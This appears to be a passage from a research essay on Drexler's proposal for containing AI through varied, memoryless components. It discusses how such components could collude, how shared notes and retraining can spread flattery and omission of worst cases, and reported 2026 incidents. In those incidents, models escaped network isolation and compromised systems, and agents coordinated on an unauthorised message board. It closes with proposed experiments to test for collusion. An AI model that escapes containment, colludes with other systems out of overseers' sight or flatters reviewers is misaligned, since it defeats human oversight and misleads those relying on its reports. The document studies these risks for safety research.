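The more general objection is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all preferred the result, however people had arranged them. Drexler answers that systems this capable would also realise that some of the others differ from them and have opposing roles, and that joint deception is risky. He agrees with Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

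Drexler's answer works better for varied components than for copies. Developers can give two components opposite rewards, but the components may not acquire opposite goals in training. Two systems with different goals might both prefer an even chance of taking control to the certainty that people will switch them off. Debate seems especially vulnerable to collusion, since it uses only two debaters and developers would often train both from one model. An architecture with many components from different developers has a better chance of preventing collusion, although nobody knows how different their training must be.

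### Links between episodes

Drexler also recommends fixed copies without memory. If each copy handles one problem and then stops, it can't later reward cooperation or punish a refusal. This separation also supports the argument for short horizons, which assumes that one episode doesn't affect the next.

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* found it very odd that pressing a button in one episode could change the reward in another. The reply was that the example deliberately breaks the independence of episodes to reveal otherwise hidden long-range behaviour. Developers of a real architecture may break that independence without noticing.

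Shared memory is one way this can happen. Suppose the components that write flood reports for a bridge project keep common notes, and one of them records that reviewers approve reports faster when the reports omit the worst case. Later components read the note, omit the worst case, and earn more approval. The first component doesn't need a goal involving its successors. If writing notes is part of its job and doesn't reduce its reward, short-horizon training doesn't discourage the note.

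The effects of tampering can also outlast an episode. In Uesato and colleagues' 3D world, moving one block corrupts only the next piece of feedback, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback. If developers don't restore the approval-recording device between episodes, one component's interference changes the rewards of all its successors.

Retraining links successive versions of a component even when every copy starts with an empty memory. Suppose 1% of a component's answers contain a subtle kind of flattery, and reviewers are twice as likely to keep those answers for training the next version. If each version reproduces the mix it learned from, the odds of flattery double each round, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, when about 56% of answers contain it. This requires no planning by any version, and each may have a short-horizon goal. Like the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues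 studied, the process selects for effects that no single episode rewards.

If several components learn from the same pool of past answers, retraining also makes them more alike. A critic trained on a proposing model's successful plans may come to miss the same flaws as that model, which weakens the diversity that Drexler relies on.

Developers can clear the memory, keep the model fixed and exclude its outputs from later training, but they then lose much of what they could learn from experience. In his own report, Drexler values that learning highly and expects large deployments to improve faster by pooling experience from many users. The two recommendations are compatible if developers keep each version fixed while it is in use and examine the pooled data before training the next. But containment then depends partly on that examination, which could miss a habit as subtle as the flattery.

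### The incidents of 2026

Containment has already failed in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July several of its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating for several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says about 1,200 agents used it, all in separate test environments.

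These agents kept up a joint effort for days, so they appear to have been built for long tasks. The incidents are therefore evidence about containment, not about short horizons. They show that developers can wrongly believe they have isolated many agents. Large numbers alone also did not prevent cooperation, but this is a weak test of Drexler's proposal because two of his conditions were not met: according to OpenAI, a single research model was mainly responsible, and the agents had found a way to communicate.

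### What would settle the question

For a single component, the most useful experiment would repeat the test of decoupled approval with human overseers. It would use actions whose true quality the experimenters know, and vary how much the overseers learn about each one, from a one-line description to the full output. The experimenters could then measure how often overseers approve something bad because it persuaded them, and how often they misjudge an action because they saw too little. If some level of detail kept both errors low, even with more persuasive models, the trade-off would be manageable.

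A version of the two-oracle problem could test for collusion. Two components would each choose one of 32 answers without communicating. Honest answers would earn a good reward, but any matching pair would earn both components more, even though the experimenters had said they did not want the components to match for the reward. Components that abandoned honesty and picked at random would match in about 3% of trials. A much higher rate would mean that they had coordinated by reasoning alike. The experimenters could compare copies of one model with models from different developers, then add shared notes to see how much difference memory makes. If Drexler is right, the rate will fall sharply as the components become more varied. If it stayed high, and rose as models became more capable, limits on communication would offer much less protection than he expects.

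Testing whether containment holds through retraining requires a longer experiment. Developers could plant a harmless habit in a small share of a component's outputs, then track it through several generations while reviewers choose the training data in the usual way. They could compare the results with a parallel line of components that never learned from earlier outputs.

Investigations of real failures can answer questions that such tests leave open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside researchers should establish after an incident, including whether copies of a model colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The finding about training matters most for deciding what to repair, because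 if training taught the agents to look for unauthorised channels, they will probably look for another after developers close one.
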